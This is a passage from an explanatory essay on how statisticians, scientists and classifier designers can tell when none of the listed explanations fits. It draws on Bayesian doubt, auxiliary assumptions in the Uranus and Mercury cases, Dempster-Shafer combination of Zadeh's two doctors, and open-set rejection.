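*Modelplasticity and Abductive Decision Making* (Mukhopadhyay, 2022) presents a method that measures the size of a misfit between a model and the data and shows its shape. The method replaces each measurement with the proportion of measurements that, according to the model, should fall below it. If the model is right, these proportions are evenly spread between 0 and 1. Mukhopadhyay tested the method on 10,000 simulated measurements, with 90% drawn from the curve a physicist expected and 10% from an extra bump centred on 25. The method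 showed an excess of measurements at about 24.85, although it was given no information about a bump. This would give the physicist a much better idea than a p-value of what to add to the list of explanations.

### Bayesian doubt

Goodness-of-fit tests don't give a probability that the true explanation is missing. In *Introducing doubt in Bayesian model comparison* (2008), the physicists Starkman, Trotta and Vaudrevange propose getting one by adding an unknown model X to the list of known models. Its prior, p(X), is the probability that the list is missing a better model, and they think values between 1 in 100,000 and 1 in 10 are often plausible. They call the posterior probability of X given the data *d* "doubt", and calculate it with Bayes' rule, as for any catch-all hypothesis.

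The usual obstacle is that the likelihood of X, p(*d* | X), is unknown. Starkman and colleagues replace it with the typical likelihood of a *good* model.

They can't use the best likelihood imaginable, which belongs to a model that predicts the exact data with certainty. For 100 coin tosses there are 2¹⁰⁰ such models, one for each sequence, so each deserves a prior of only about 2⁻¹⁰⁰. They use this estimate instead:

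ln p(*d* | X) = −χ²(*m*, α)/2 − (*k*/2) ln *n*

Here *n* is the number of data points, *k* is the number of adjustable quantities X is assumed to have, and *m* is *n* − *k*. The quantile χ²(*m*, α) is the value that a correct model's chi-square stays below in a fraction α of data sets. The formula omits constants that cancel in comparisons between models.

The first term represents how well X fits. Starkman and colleagues set it using a high quantile of the chi-square distribution, such as 0.95. The typical value for a correct model, about *m*, would be too strict, because a correct model has a higher chi-square about half the time. The second term is a penalty for adjustable quantities, because a model with many of them can fit almost anything. With 100 data points, one adjustable quantity and α = 0.95, the quantile is 123.2 and the estimate is −61.6 − 2.3 = −63.9.

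Doubt rises whenever this estimate is higher than the average likelihood of the known models. A nonzero prior p(X) affects how far doubt rises, but not whether it rises.

Starkman and colleagues tested the method on simulated data from a sloping line through the origin, with random noise added. When the sloping line was the only known model, doubt should have fallen, but with 100 data points and α at 0.95, it rose in about 14% of 1,000 simulated data sets. This rate differs from 5% (1 − α) because the likelihood of the known model also depends on the width of its prior over the possible slopes.

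They therefore choose α by simulation. They generate 10,000 data sets from the best known model, calculate the doubt for each, and adjust α until doubt rises wrongly in only, say, 5% of them. For the sloping line and 100 data points, this requires an α of 0.987, and lowering the rate to 1% requires 0.998.

Starkman and colleagues then removed the sloping line, leaving a flat line as the only known model, and set the prior for X at 1 in 100,000. With five or more data points, doubt rose to practically 1 in every simulated data set. The flat line must have fitted the data very badly. The true slope was 0.1 and the noise had a standard deviation of 1, so five points can reveal the slope this clearly only if they are spread over a long stretch of the line. Starkman and colleagues acknowledge that doubt will not rise if the unknown model predicts nearly the same data as a known one.

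The method is not fully Bayesian, as the paper also acknowledges, because α depends on data that might have occurred but didn't. The resulting probability is best treated as a calibrated warning that the known models fit worse than a good model should. Its exact value depends on what we assume a good model would be like.

### Doubting the standard model of cosmology

March and colleagues applied the idea to dark energy, the unknown cause of the accelerating expansion of the universe. In the standard model, the density of dark energy never changes. They compared this model and three variants with an X in which dark energy's properties could change over time in almost any way.

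They also replaced the estimate for X with an upper limit. They found the version of X that fitted the data best and did not penalise its flexibility, so no model of that kind could do better. Even so, it made the full data set only about three times as probable as the standard model did. With a prior of 1%, doubt rose to about 6%.

That rise is misleading because the probability of the standard model also rose, from 25% to just over 50%. Both gained probability that the three variants lost. March and colleagues therefore take doubt seriously only if the probability of the best known model falls. As a rule of thumb, the prior for X multiplied by its advantage over the best known model should be much greater than 1. Here the product was about 0.03.

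Their conclusion that there was little room for a better model applies only to models like X. They did not consider, for example, most theories that change the law of gravity.

To do the same calculation for the coin, let X be a coin with any fixed bias, and give it a prior of 1%. The best-fitting version is a fair coin, which makes 50 heads in 100 tosses 7.7 times as probable as a bias of 0.6 does. Doubt rises to 13%, and the probability of 0.6 is still 86%. After 500 heads in 1,000 tosses, the fair coin makes the result about 730 million times as probable, and doubt is above 99.9999%. This agrees with the distances of 2.0 and 6.5 standard deviations. It also shows that the evidence against 0.6 was weak after 100 tosses, and that the p-value of 4% was not the probability that 0.6 was true.

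### Comparing explanations with a deliberately crude model

Laskey's method uses a much simpler comparison, a "straw model" that nobody has to believe. It only has to be easy to calculate and likely to fit better than the current model when the current model is wrong.

Suppose a diagnostic program covers two equally common diseases. One causes a rash in 99% of patients and a cough in 1%, and the other causes a cough in 99% and a rash in 1%. A patient arrives with both symptoms. The program gives each disease a posterior probability of 50%, as it would in an ordinary tie, even though it gave this combination of symptoms a prior probability of only 0.0099. A straw model that treats the symptoms as unrelated, each with a probability of one half, gives the combination a probability of 0.25, about 25 times as high. The patient's symptoms don't fit either disease, and may come from one that the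 program doesn't cover.

Laskey proves that the probability of a straw model beating a correct model by a factor of more than 2^K is less than 2^−K. For example, if a program's model is correct, a straw model will beat it by a factor of more than 25 for fewer than 1 patient in 25. This is because the straw model's probabilities can't add up to more than one, so it can't give much higher probabilities than the correct model to many of the results that the correct model expects.

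The straw model has to be chosen before the data are seen, because anyone can invent a model afterwards that fits them perfectly. Laskey also warns that the patient may be a rare case that the program does cover, such as an uncommon form of a listed disease. If so, further evidence for the rare explanation would usually reduce the straw model's advantage.

Laskey's *Bayesian Meta-Reasoning* (2013), first presented in 1992, removes the straw model. This version of the test averages the logarithm of the probability that the model gave to each observation, and compares the result with the average the model predicts. It works for the 0.6 hypothesis, but a fair-coin hypothesis can never fail, because heads and tails both have a probability of one half and the average is the same even if every toss lands heads. More generally, Laskey points out that the test can miss wrong assumptions about how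 variables are related if the model's probabilities were estimated from the data. She proposes repeating the test within subgroups, though when many tests are run, some will fail by chance.

*Intelligent prospector v2.0* (Mern, Corso and colleagues, 2024) describes a computer program that plans drilling for copper using several hypotheses from geologists about the structure of a deposit. The program also calculates the likelihood of a crude "maximum-entropy" model, in which the thickness and richness of the ore vary at random from place to place. This model is certainly false, because real deposits have spatial structure. If it still fits much better than every geological hypothesis, the geologists need new hypotheses.

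In one simulated example, random noise fit the data better than two wrong hypotheses after two boreholes and better than a third after seven, but it never fit better than the correct one. Without this comparison with noise, a program whose list omitted the correct hypothesis abandoned a profitable deposit. Over 17 simulated deposits, the boreholes that the program chose exposed the false hypotheses sooner on average than drilling on a regular grid, which did not expose them all.

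The test was somewhat favourable, because Mern and colleagues matched the noise model to the range of values in the simulated deposits, which a prospector would have to estimate. Comparison with random noise also rules out only very poor hypotheses, so one that does better than noise may still be false. Starkman's X can flag a hypothesis that is merely worse than a good model should be.

### Should anyone reject a model before there is a better one?

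Many Bayesians see little point in rejecting a model when no better one is available. Gelman and Shalizi discuss an argument for this view by the statistician Mark Schervish. He argues that rejecting every explanation you are willing to consider leaves you with nothing, and that if you are willing to consider others, you should add them to your list and recalculate.

Gelman and Shalizi, like Barnard, think that nobody can complete such a list. They also point out that scientists recognise failing theories before they have replacements. By the early twentieth century, Newtonian physics could not account for Mercury's orbit or the way hot objects radiate. It was clear that something had to change, even though relativity and quantum mechanics did not yet exist. Physicists today agree that general relativity and the standard model of particle physics are incompatible, so they can't both be exactly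 right, but nobody yet has an accepted replacement.

Waiting for a better model before testing the current one can also prevent people from finding a better one. Gelman once studied the effects of redrawing electoral districts in American states, using a model in which redrawing shifted the advantage between the parties by a constant amount. He and his colleague tried a different model only after a graph showed that the first did not fit. The new model showed that redrawing mainly reduced the advantage of whichever party had one.

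The objection is more convincing as advice about which model to use. Engineers still use Newton's laws, and someone who had to predict the next toss using either 0.3 or 0.6 should choose 0.6. But we can use the least bad model without believing it, and a report that gives 0.6 a probability of 99.9% should add that 0.6 fits the data badly.

A logical version of the objection is that an improbable result counts against an explanation only if another explanation would make it more probable, so a test with no stated rival must contain a hidden one. *The Language of Betting as a Strategy for Statistical and Scientific Communication* (2019) shows how to find this rival by treating the test as a bet against the hypothesis, at odds that would be fair if the hypothesis were true. Multiplying the probability of each result under the hypothesis by the bet's payoff per unit staked gives a new set of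 probabilities, which is the implied alternative.

An ordinary test at the 5% level is like a bet that pays 20 times the stake if the result falls in the rejection region and nothing otherwise. Its implied alternative is a coin that always produces a result in that region, which is rarely a sensible hypothesis. A better bet against a 0.6 probability of heads would use the probabilities of a fair coin as the alternative. It would turn £1 into £7.70 after 50 heads in 100 tosses and about £730 million after 500 heads in 1,000. *On the nineteenth-century origins of significance testing and p-hacking* (2026) recommends presenting tests as bets partly because everyone understands that a bet has to be made before the result is known.

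This version of the objection is correct, but the rival can be very vague. Counting heads is useful if the coin might have some other bias, and counting switches between heads and tails is useful if the tosses might influence one another. We can suspect either without a specific explanation, so we can answer "none of these" before we know what to add to the list.

### What no fit test can detect

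A fit test cannot distinguish between explanations that predict the same data. Contaminated strips and a kitchen that infects every dish both predict five positive strips with certainty, so both fit perfectly, even though at least one is false. To tell them apart, the inspector would need a different kind of evidence, such as the result from a strip that has touched no food.

It also cannot expose an explanation flexible enough to fit anything. For example, if we allow every coin toss its own bias, we can account for any sequence of heads and tails. Gelman and Shalizi follow the philosopher Deborah Mayo in asking how likely an explanation would have been to pass if it were false. Passing is good evidence only if that was unlikely.

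Even a severe test covers only the features someone chose to examine, under the conditions that produced the data. A coin model that passes every test when one person tosses the coin may fail when somebody else tosses it. When a prediction fails, the test doesn't show whether the explanation or the strips were at fault.

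## Deciding whether the explanations, the assumptions or the evidence are at fault

"Careless" predicts how many strips will turn positive only if the strips work and the dishes become infected independently. These are auxiliary assumptions, background assumptions that people need in order to draw a prediction from an explanation. The physicist Pierre Duhem argued in the early twentieth century that an experiment never tests a hypothesis on its own, only together with a group of such assumptions. If a hypothesis H and assumptions A₁, A₂, …, Aₙ jointly predict a result that doesn't occur, all that follows is

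not (H and A₁ and A₂ and … and Aₙ)

At least one member of the group is false, but the experiment doesn't show which. So even if every explanation on a list fits badly, one of them may still be right, because the bad fit may come from a false assumption they all share.

Small doubts about assumptions add up quickly. If a prediction needs ten independent assumptions and each is 95% likely to be true, the chance that all ten are true is only about 60%.

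The philosopher W. V. Quine extended Duhem's point from physics to all beliefs and concluded that no single observation forces anyone to give up any particular belief. *How to never be wrong* (Gershman, 2018) treats the problem as one of dividing the blame and illustrates it with two planets that strayed from their predicted orbits.

### Uranus and Mercury

After the discovery of Uranus in 1781, astronomers found that it strayed from the path they had calculated from Newton's law of gravity. By the mid-1840s it was about two arcminutes out of place, roughly a fifteenth of the width of the full moon. The calculation assumed that astronomers knew of every body large enough to pull Uranus noticeably off course. In 1845 and 1846, John Couch Adams and Urbain Le Verrier independently calculated where an unknown planet must be if it was causing the discrepancy. Observers in Berlin found Neptune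 within one degree of Le Verrier's position in September 1846, which showed that the assumption was at fault rather than Newton's law.

Mercury's orbit is an ellipse, and the point where it comes closest to the sun moves round by about 575 arcseconds per century. The pull of the other planets accounts for about 532 of these. In 1859 Le Verrier put the unexplained part at 38 arcseconds per century, and later astronomers corrected this to 43. At that rate the discrepancy takes more than 8,000 years to add up to one degree.

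Le Verrier again proposed an unknown planet, Vulcan, inside Mercury's orbit. He died convinced that it existed, and Gershman notes that many astronomers later reported seeing it. But in 1915 Albert Einstein showed that general relativity accounts for the 43 arcseconds without an extra planet, so this time Newton's law was at fault.

Le Verrier explained the discrepancies in the orbits of Uranus and Mercury in the same way, by proposing an unseen planet, and the smaller discrepancy, Mercury's, did more damage to Newton's theory. Neither the size of a discrepancy nor the plausibility of the proposed fix shows where the fault lies. The most useful evidence came from looking for the proposed planets. Astronomers found Neptune near its predicted position, but nobody could reliably find Vulcan.

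### Anomalies and paradigms

Newtonian physics was also a paradigm, a broad framework that guides research and generates many specific explanations. In *The Structure of Scientific Revolutions* (1962), Thomas Kuhn called a result an anomaly if it conflicts with what the paradigm leads scientists to expect. He wrote that scientists normally treat an anomaly as a puzzle to solve with the paradigm's own methods, and if they fail, their colleagues blame them rather than the paradigm.

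This patience is often justified. For about sixty years after Newton, calculations gave only half the observed motion of the point where the moon comes closest to the earth. Some people proposed changing the law of gravity, but in 1750 Alexis Clairaut showed that the mistake was in the mathematics. Physicists also tolerated Mercury's anomaly for half a century without seriously doubting Newton's law.

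In Kuhn's account, an anomaly may lead to a crisis if it goes unsolved for long enough, especially if it affects something fundamental or blocks practical work. Scientists then try more and more versions of the paradigm and begin to question its basic ideas, but they abandon the paradigm only when they have another to replace it. Kuhn is describing how scientists behave, so his account leaves open how patient they should be with an anomaly.

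Calculating the likelihood of the paradigm may not settle this, because Bayesians who accept the same paradigm can get different answers. A paradigm covers many specific versions, so its likelihood is a weighted average of theirs, like that of the catch-all hypothesis. Each version may make a definite prediction, but the paradigm doesn't determine how probable each version is. Newton's law, for example, doesn't determine how many planets there are. Suppose one astronomer in 1840 gives an unknown planet beyond Uranus a probability of 10%, and thinks it could have disturbed Uranus in any of 1,000 equally probable ways. If Uranus would have kept to its path without such a planet, the observed disturbance has a likelihood of 0.1 × 0.001, or 1 in 10,000. Another astronomer, who also accepts Newton's law, gives the planet a probability of 50% and distinguishes only 100 equally probable disturbances.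 This astronomer gets a likelihood of 1 in 200, which is 50 times as high.

One of two ways to assess how well a paradigm fits the evidence is to fix the auxiliary assumptions in advance. If astronomers write down the planets, their masses and the accuracy of the telescopes before they observe, they have a specific explanation with a definite likelihood, and can use an ordinary test of fit. A failure then counts against the paradigm and the assumptions taken together, though not necessarily against the paradigm itself.

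The other option is to let people add assumptions afterwards but count them against the explanation, because an added assumption may have been improbable beforehand and could have accommodated many other results. The first astronomer's figure of 1 in 10,000 accounts for both problems. Someone who fits a planet's mass and orbit to the data and then gives those data a likelihood of 1 ignores both.

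An added assumption can be justified if it correctly predicts something new. If Le Verrier's calculation had been worthless but some undiscovered planet had happened to exist, the chance of finding it within one degree of his predicted position would have been only about 1 in 180. The philosopher Imre Lakatos used such predictions to judge research programmes. He described a programme as having a "hard core" of central claims and a "protective belt" of auxiliary hypotheses that scientists may change. In his view, a programme makes progress if these changes lead to new predictions and some of them turn out to be correct.

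By contrast, George FitzGerald and Hendrik Lorentz tried to save the theory that light travels through an ether after the experiments of Albert Michelson and Edward Morley seemed to contradict it. They proposed electrical effects of exactly the size needed to explain why those experiments had not detected the ether. The philosopher Karl Popper complained that this merely restored agreement between theory and experiment.

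### When it is reasonable to protect a theory

Gershman argues that blaming an auxiliary assumption instead of a theory can be perfectly rational. He uses a formula from the philosopher Michael Strevens. Let *h* be the theory, *a* the auxiliary assumption and *d* an observation that is impossible if both are true and certain otherwise. Then

P(h | d) = P(h) × (1 − P(a | h)) / (1 − P(a | h) × P(h))

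The numerator is the prior probability that the theory is true and the assumption false. The denominator is the prior probability that they are not both true. The table shows the probability of the theory after the failed prediction.

| Prior of the theory | Assumption 50% probable | Assumption 90% probable | Assumption 99% probable |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0.33 | 0.09 | 0.01 |
| 0.90 | 0.82 | 0.47 | 0.08 |
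| 0.99 | 0.98 | 0.91 | 0.50 |

The failed prediction always lowers the probability of the theory, but only very little if the theory was well supported and the assumption was doubtful. With the ten 95% assumptions above, a theory that starts at 0.90 falls only to 0.78. People who keep believing such a theory need not be stubborn or biased. The table also shows that they should stop protecting it if the assumption is much better established than the theory, because the failure then counts mostly against the theory.

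The formula requires people to expect that some other auxiliary hypothesis would make the surprising observation nearly certain. Gershman cites evidence that people do think this way. In one experiment, four-year-olds who saw a cause produce its effect only some of the time inferred that something hidden was blocking it, rather than that it worked by chance. This evidence helps explain why beliefs are so robust, but it doesn't show that the expectation is correct. Gershman sets aside the philosophical dispute over whether people should reason by this formula, and admits that such strong expectations can lead to preposterous beliefs.

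The formula also sets the likelihood of the observation too high, which matters when the list of explanations is incomplete. It uses a likelihood of 1 if the theory is true and the assumption false, and also if the theory is false. But neither "Newton was right but a planet is missing" nor "Newton was wrong" predicts 43 arcseconds with certainty. The formula's answer depends only on the ratio of the two likelihoods, so it would be the same if both were 1 in 1,000.

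Some invented numbers for Mercury show how the verdict can change. Suppose Newton's theory has a prior probability of 0.99, and the assumption that no planet is missing has a probability of 0.9. The discrepancy in Mercury's orbit rules out the possibility that Newton's theory is right and no planet is missing. Either Newton's theory is right and a planet is missing, which had a prior probability of 0.099, or some other theory is right, which had a prior probability of 0.01.

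| What astronomers learn | Probability of Newton's theory | Probability of some other theory |
|---|---|---|
| Mercury's orbit shifts by an unexplained 43 arcseconds per century, which has a likelihood of 1 in 1,000 either way | 0.91 | 0.09 |
| Searches that had a 90% chance of finding the missing planet find nothing | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| General relativity, with a prior of 0.001 taken from the 0.01, predicts the figure exactly | 0.01 | 0.99 |

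On these numbers, Le Verrier was right to look for Vulcan in 1859. After the failed searches, "none of these" was as probable as Newton's theory, even though nobody had an alternative. That figure of one half depends on the likelihood of 1 in 1,000 for unknown theories, which nobody in the nineteenth century could have justified. The drop to 0.01 depends much less on that likelihood, because general relativity supplied an actual prediction.

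### Belief masses

Conflicting sources of evidence create a similar problem. If two witnesses contradict each other, one may be mistaken, they may be describing different events, or the truth may be something neither has considered. Dempster–Shafer theory is one way to combine such reports.

In this theory, a source distributes a total of 1 over *sets* of candidates, and each set's share is its belief mass. Mass on the set {dishwasher, fridge} supports the claim that one of the two machines leaked but doesn't favour either. In *Belief Functions and the Transferable Belief Model*, Smets (2000) gives the example of a witness who says that a killer is male and whose testimony is 70% reliable. Someone who starts with equal probabilities for a man and a woman would calculate a probability of 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.5 = 0.85 that the killer is male. With belief masses, "male" gets 0.7 and the remaining 0.3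 goes to {male, female}, because unreliable testimony gives no information about the killer's sex.

Now suppose Phil and Tom are the only male suspects. The mass of 0.7 is then on {Phil, Tom}, and if Phil turns out to be innocent, all of it moves to Tom. Smets named his version of the theory the transferable belief model after this transfer.

Shafer did not allow any belief mass on the empty set, which contains no candidates, but Smets does. Fioretti (2023), in *Sherlock Holmes Doesn't Play Dice*, explains that mass on the whole list of candidates represents suspended judgment, while mass on the empty set represents the fear that something may happen that nobody has yet imagined. Belief masses can therefore distinguish "undecided" from "none of these", which a 50-50 posterior cannot do.

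### Zadeh's two doctors

Whether mass on the empty set measures "none of these" depends on how it gets there. *Zadeh Example*, from the R statistics package dst, works through the best-known test case, which comes from the computer scientist Lotfi Zadeh. Two doctors examine the same patient. One assigns 0.99 to meningitis and 0.01 to a brain tumour, while the other assigns 0.99 to concussion and 0.01 to a brain tumour.

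To combine the two opinions, we multiply each mass from one doctor by each mass from the other and assign the product to what the two sets have in common.

| | Second doctor: concussion, 0.99 | Second doctor: tumour, 0.01 |
|---|---|---|
| **First doctor: meningitis, 0.99** | nothing in common, 0.9801 | nothing in common, 0.0099 |
| **First doctor: tumour, 0.01** | nothing in common, 0.0099 | tumour, 0.0001 |

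The three products that pair different diagnoses add up to 0.9999. Dempster's rule discards them and divides what is left by 1 − 0.9999. The tumour then gets 0.0001/0.0001, or 1, so a diagnosis that both doctors considered very improbable becomes certain.

As in the restaurant problem, division hides how badly the surviving explanation did. But the conclusion follows if both doctors are completely reliable and the patient has exactly one of the three conditions. The first doctor gave no mass to concussion and the second gave none to meningitis, so only the tumour is left. The absurd result is a reason to doubt those assumptions.

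A 1% doubt about each doctor is enough to change the tumour from certain to nearly ruled out. *Conjunctive and Disjunctive Combination of Belief Functions* (Denœux, 2007) describes a standard way to allow for an unreliable source, called discounting, which moves part of the source's mass to the whole list. If we treat each doctor as 99% reliable, each keeps 99% of the original masses and puts 0.01 on "any of the three". Dempster's rule then gives meningitis and concussion about 0.49 each and the tumour about 0.015.

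Smets's rule uses the same multiplication but leaves out the division, so 0.9999 stays on the empty set. *The Nature of the Unnormalized Beliefs Encountered in the Transferable Belief Model* (Smets, 2013; first presented in 1992) distinguishes an "open-world" context, which allows mass on the empty set, from a closed one. In an open world the list may omit the true diagnosis, so we can read the 0.9999 as strong support for "none of these". That seems more sensible than concluding that the patient certainly has a tumour, and it would prompt the doctors to consider a fourth diagnosis.

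### What else ends up on the empty set

The computer scientist Milan Daniel objects that this reading mixes up different things, because mass also reaches the empty set when sources conflict with each other, and even when a single source divides its belief among several candidates. In one of his examples, two people agree completely that a six-sided die is fair, so each gives every face a mass of 1/6. When their opinions are combined, the cases where both name the same face have a total mass of 6 × 1/36, or 1/6, and the other 5/6 goes to the empty set. On the reading Daniel rejects, that 5/6 would mean the die is very likely to land on an edge or do something else that neither person listed.

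Repeated combination makes the problem worse. Powell, Roberts and Marshall, in *Pitfalls for recursive iteration in set based fusion*, repeatedly combine a forecast that gives snow 0.9 and rain 0.1. Although the forecast never changes, the mass on the empty set grows to about 0.65 after ten forecasts and 0.93 after twenty-five. Mass that reaches the empty set can never leave it, because the empty set has nothing in common with any candidate. Lefèvre and Elouedi, in *How to preserve the conflict as an alarm*, point out that the mass on the empty set therefore tends towards 1 as the number of combinations grows, whether or not anything is wrong.

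Some of this comes from misusing the rule, which requires distinct pieces of evidence. The general idea, Denœux explains, is that nobody should count the same item twice, and a forecaster who repeats yesterday's forecast may have no new evidence. But the objection still holds for separate sources. Smets himself interpreted mass on the empty set as a sign of either an incomplete list of explanations or a conflict between sources, and the number alone doesn't show which applies.

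*Conflict management in information fusion with belief functions* (Martin, 2017) describes a different measure, a distance between two sets of belief masses that is zero when they are identical. It is 0 for the two people with the die and 0.99 for the two doctors. So the doctors really do disagree, but the distance doesn't show why.

Martin sorts the rules for combining evidence by what they assume about the cause of a conflict. Applied to the doctors, they give very different answers:

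| Assumption | What to do with the conflicting mass | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Both doctors are reliable and the list is complete. | Discard it and divide. | A tumour, 1 |
| Both doctors are reliable but the list may be incomplete. | Leave it on the empty set. | None of these, 0.9999 |
| The doctors know too little. | Move it to the whole list. | Undecided, 0.9999 |
| At least one doctor is right, but we don't know which. | Give each product to "one diagnosis or the other". | Meningitis or concussion, 0.9801 |
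| The doctors rely on the same evidence. | Average the two opinions instead of multiplying. | Meningitis 0.495, concussion 0.495, tumour 0.01 |

Another possibility is that the patient has both meningitis and a concussion. Skau, Bowers and colleagues (2025) report a similar reply to a weather version of the example, where rain and snow can fall together, in their Los Alamos National Laboratory guide, *Open World Dempster-Shafer Theory/The Transferable Belief Model with Intervals*. If each doctor means that the patient has the condition named and perhaps others, the opinions don't conflict, and "both meningitis and concussion" gets 0.9801.

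The arithmetic can't show which of these rows to use, because each row starts by assuming what went wrong. The mass on the empty set is better treated as a warning that something is wrong than as the probability of "none of these". Denœux mentions a proposal to trace the source of a large conflict and revise the assumptions accordingly, which seems the right response.

### Giving the missing explanation its own place

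Daniel proposes adding a catch-all called "new" to the list, so that support for something unlisted is no longer assigned to the empty set along with ordinary disagreement. He imagines an observer who knows only European animals and travels to Africa. The observer could put mass on {horse, new} after seeing a zebra, since it might be an odd horse, and on "new" alone after seeing an elephant.

This separates the two ideas, but Zadeh's problem can still affect "new". Suppose each doctor gives "new" a mass of 0.05 and reduces the favourite diagnosis from 0.99 to 0.94. Multiplying the two doctors' masses gives 0.0025 for "new" and 0.0001 for the tumour, and dividing each by their total raises "new" to about 0.96. The result is high for the same reason as the tumour's was before: both doctors left "new" open, while each excluded the other's favourite. If one of them is mistaken, 0.96 is far too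 high.

Skau and colleagues instead let sources assign mass to the claim that something is not the case. In their weather example, one forecaster is sure that it won't hail and 90% sure that it won't snow, while another is sure that it won't rain and 90% sure that it won't snow. Neither says what *will* fall. Combining the two gives 0.99 to "not rain, snow or hail", which allows for sleet, though it was not on their list.

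This is a much better argument for "none of these" than the doctors' disagreement, provided that both forecasters have evidence against the candidates they exclude. The first doctor may have given concussion no mass only because meningitis looked so likely, whereas a doctor who has examined a scan and found no sign of concussion has evidence against concussion itself. Before combining opinions, it is worth asking each source which candidates the evidence rules out and which it only makes less likely than a favourite.

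### Finding the fault

People can often locate the fault by changing one thing at a time and seeing whether the misfit disappears. The table shows what to expect when there is only one fault.

| Check | Bad evidence | False assumption | Missing explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repeat the observation with a different instrument or observer. | The misfit disappears. | It remains. | It remains. |
| Measure what the assumption takes for granted, and recalculate. | The misfit remains. | It disappears. | It remains. |
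| Use the same instruments and assumptions on a case where the right explanation is known. | The observation is wrong. | The prediction is wrong. | Observation and prediction agree. |
| Add a new explanation and test something else that it predicts. | The new prediction usually fails. | It usually fails. | It succeeds if the new explanation is right. |

These checks work only if they are independent of the original mistake. Two observers who use strips from the same contaminated batch will agree and both be wrong. A known case is also useful only if it depends on the doubtful assumption. Newton's law worked very well for the outer planets once astronomers had accounted for Neptune, but those planets are too far from the sun to reveal the error that shows up in Mercury's orbit.

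Checking the observations first is usually easiest. Astronomers kept finding Mercury's anomaly as their measurements improved, which suggested that the observations were not at fault. They then had to check the calculation, as Clairaut had done for the moon, and look for unseen matter near the sun. Each check that found no fault in the data or the assumptions made a fault in the theory more probable, and the increase was larger if the check would have been likely to detect an existing fault.

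The hospital should first check that the two doctors are talking about the same patient, because Martin warns against combining sources that describe different things. If they are, it can find out whether they saw the same test results and how often each has been right about similar patients. It should also ask whether the patient could have two of the conditions at once. If one doctor is right, a new test that distinguishes meningitis from concussion would show which. If reliable tests rule out both conditions and a scan shows no tumour, the doctors have good grounds for answering "none of these", which they did not have from the 0.9999 alone.

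## Classifiers that reject cases outside their known categories

A classifier is a program that assigns each case to one of several known classes, such as the three diagnoses the doctors considered. It learns these classes from examples that people have labelled, known as training data. Unless it can decline to answer, it will give one of the three diagnoses even to a patient with a fourth disease.

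### How an unfamiliar case gets a confident label

A typical neural-network classifier calculates a score for each class, which can be any number, and then turns the scores into probabilities with a formula called softmax:

P(class *i*) = exp(*g*ᵢ) / [exp(*g*₁) + exp(*g*₂) + … + exp(*g*_K)]

Here *g*ᵢ is the score of class *i*, and *K* is the number of known classes. Dividing by the total makes the probabilities add up to one. Cheng, Zhang and Liu (2023) point out in *Unified Classification and Rejection* that a known class can therefore get a high probability even when the case belongs to none of the known classes.

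If a picture scores 2 for "cat" and 0 for "dog", softmax gives "cat" a probability of 0.88. Scores of −8 and −10 give the same probability, because softmax depends only on the difference between the scores. Like the food inspector's posteriors, the 0.88 therefore can't show whether either class fits the picture well.

An unfamiliar picture may still get a high score. Li, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, give the example of a cat-and-dog classifier that has to label an aeroplane. Its training rewarded only features that separate cats from dogs, so an aeroplane that happens to have one of those features can get a confident label even though it looks nothing like either animal.

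In *Catching Disguised Transients with ASTRANet*, Sasli, Xu and colleagues (2026) tested a classifier on the spectra of 11 blazars, galaxies whose bright jets point almost straight at the earth. The training data contained no blazars. The classifier labelled ten of them as cataclysmic variables, a type of flaring double star, with an average confidence of 0.79.

### Between the classes, or far from all of them

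Suppose a machine sorts two equally common kinds of bean by length and width. Kind A averages 10 mm by 6 mm, and kind B averages 14 mm by 6 mm. In both kinds, length and width vary independently and normally, each with a standard deviation of 1 mm. Bayes' rule then gives odds of exp(4(*L* − 12)) to 1 for B over A, where *L* is the length in millimetres. Width cancels out because it has the same distribution in both kinds.

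| Object | Length and width (mm) | Distance from the nearer average (mm) | Probability of B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary bean | (14, 7) | 1.0 | 0.9997 |
| Borderline bean | (12, 6) | 2.0 | 0.5 |
| Pebble | (18, 12) | 7.2 | 0.99999999996 |
| Marble | (12, 12) | 6.3 | 0.5 |

The machine is more confident that the pebble is a B than that the ordinary bean is one. Pires, Barandas and colleagues note in *Towards Knowledge Uncertainty Estimation for Open Set Recognition* (2020) that most classifiers, like this one, become more confident as a case gets further from the boundary between classes.

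In 1970, C. K. Chow published the standard rule for declining to answer. It rejects a case if no class has a posterior probability of at least 1 − *t* (Dalitz, 2009, *Reject Options and Confidence Measures for kNN Classifiers*). Of all rules with the same error rate, it rejects the fewest cases. The best value of *t* is the loss from a rejection divided by the loss from an error. If a rejection causes a tenth of the loss that an error does, *t* is 0.1, and the machine should reject everything between about 11.45 and 12.55 mm long.

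Chow assumed that the list of classes was complete. His rule rejects the borderline bean, as it should, but accepts the pebble. It rejects the marble only because the marble is 12 mm across. It would accept a 14 mm marble as a B, with a calculated probability of 0.9997.

In 1993, Bernard Dubuisson and Mylène Masson named Chow's kind of rejection "ambiguity rejection" and added "distance rejection" for cases too far from all the training examples. About 95% of each kind of bean lies within 2.45 mm of its average. If the machine rejects anything further than that from both averages, it rejects the pebble and the marbles but keeps the borderline bean, so it needs one test for "undecided" and another for "none of these".

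Distance rejection can also exclude cases that belong to a known category. Ruggieri and Pugnana (2025), in *Things Machine Learning Models Know That They Don't Know*, mention a medical program that makes no predictions for patients younger than those in its training data, even though a younger patient may well have one of the listed conditions. Out-of-distribution detection means finding any case that comes from a different source than the training data, whether it belongs to a new class or is an unusual member of an old one.

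### Leaving room for an unknown class

A distance threshold assumes that unseen cases lie far from the known ones in the features the program measures. This is reasonable for beans and pebbles, but a neural network learns its own features. Li and colleagues trained one on pictures of aeroplanes, cats and trucks, then showed it dogs. Its features for dogs largely overlapped with those for cats. Given a random dog picture and a random picture from the known categories, a distance-based detector would rank the dog as more unusual only 53.7% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

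Some detectors estimate how common cases like the new one are among the known classes, and reject it if this density is low. Li and colleagues object that a low density doesn't show that the case is more probable under some other source. Working that out requires knowing how probable the case is if it comes from outside the known classes, which is the likelihood that the catch-all hypothesis lacks. In one of their tests, models that described the known images better were worse at detecting images from outside the known classes.

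Another method is to add a class called "other" and train it on examples from outside the known categories. Dalitz warns that "unknown" can't simply be one more class, because nobody knows how its members are distributed. Li and colleagues trained a classifier on keyboards and porcupines, with cups and skyscrapers as examples of "other". It correctly put bottles and cans in "other", since they resemble cups, but had trouble with hamsters and mice, which are more like porcupines. The method relies on future outside cases resembling those in the training data.

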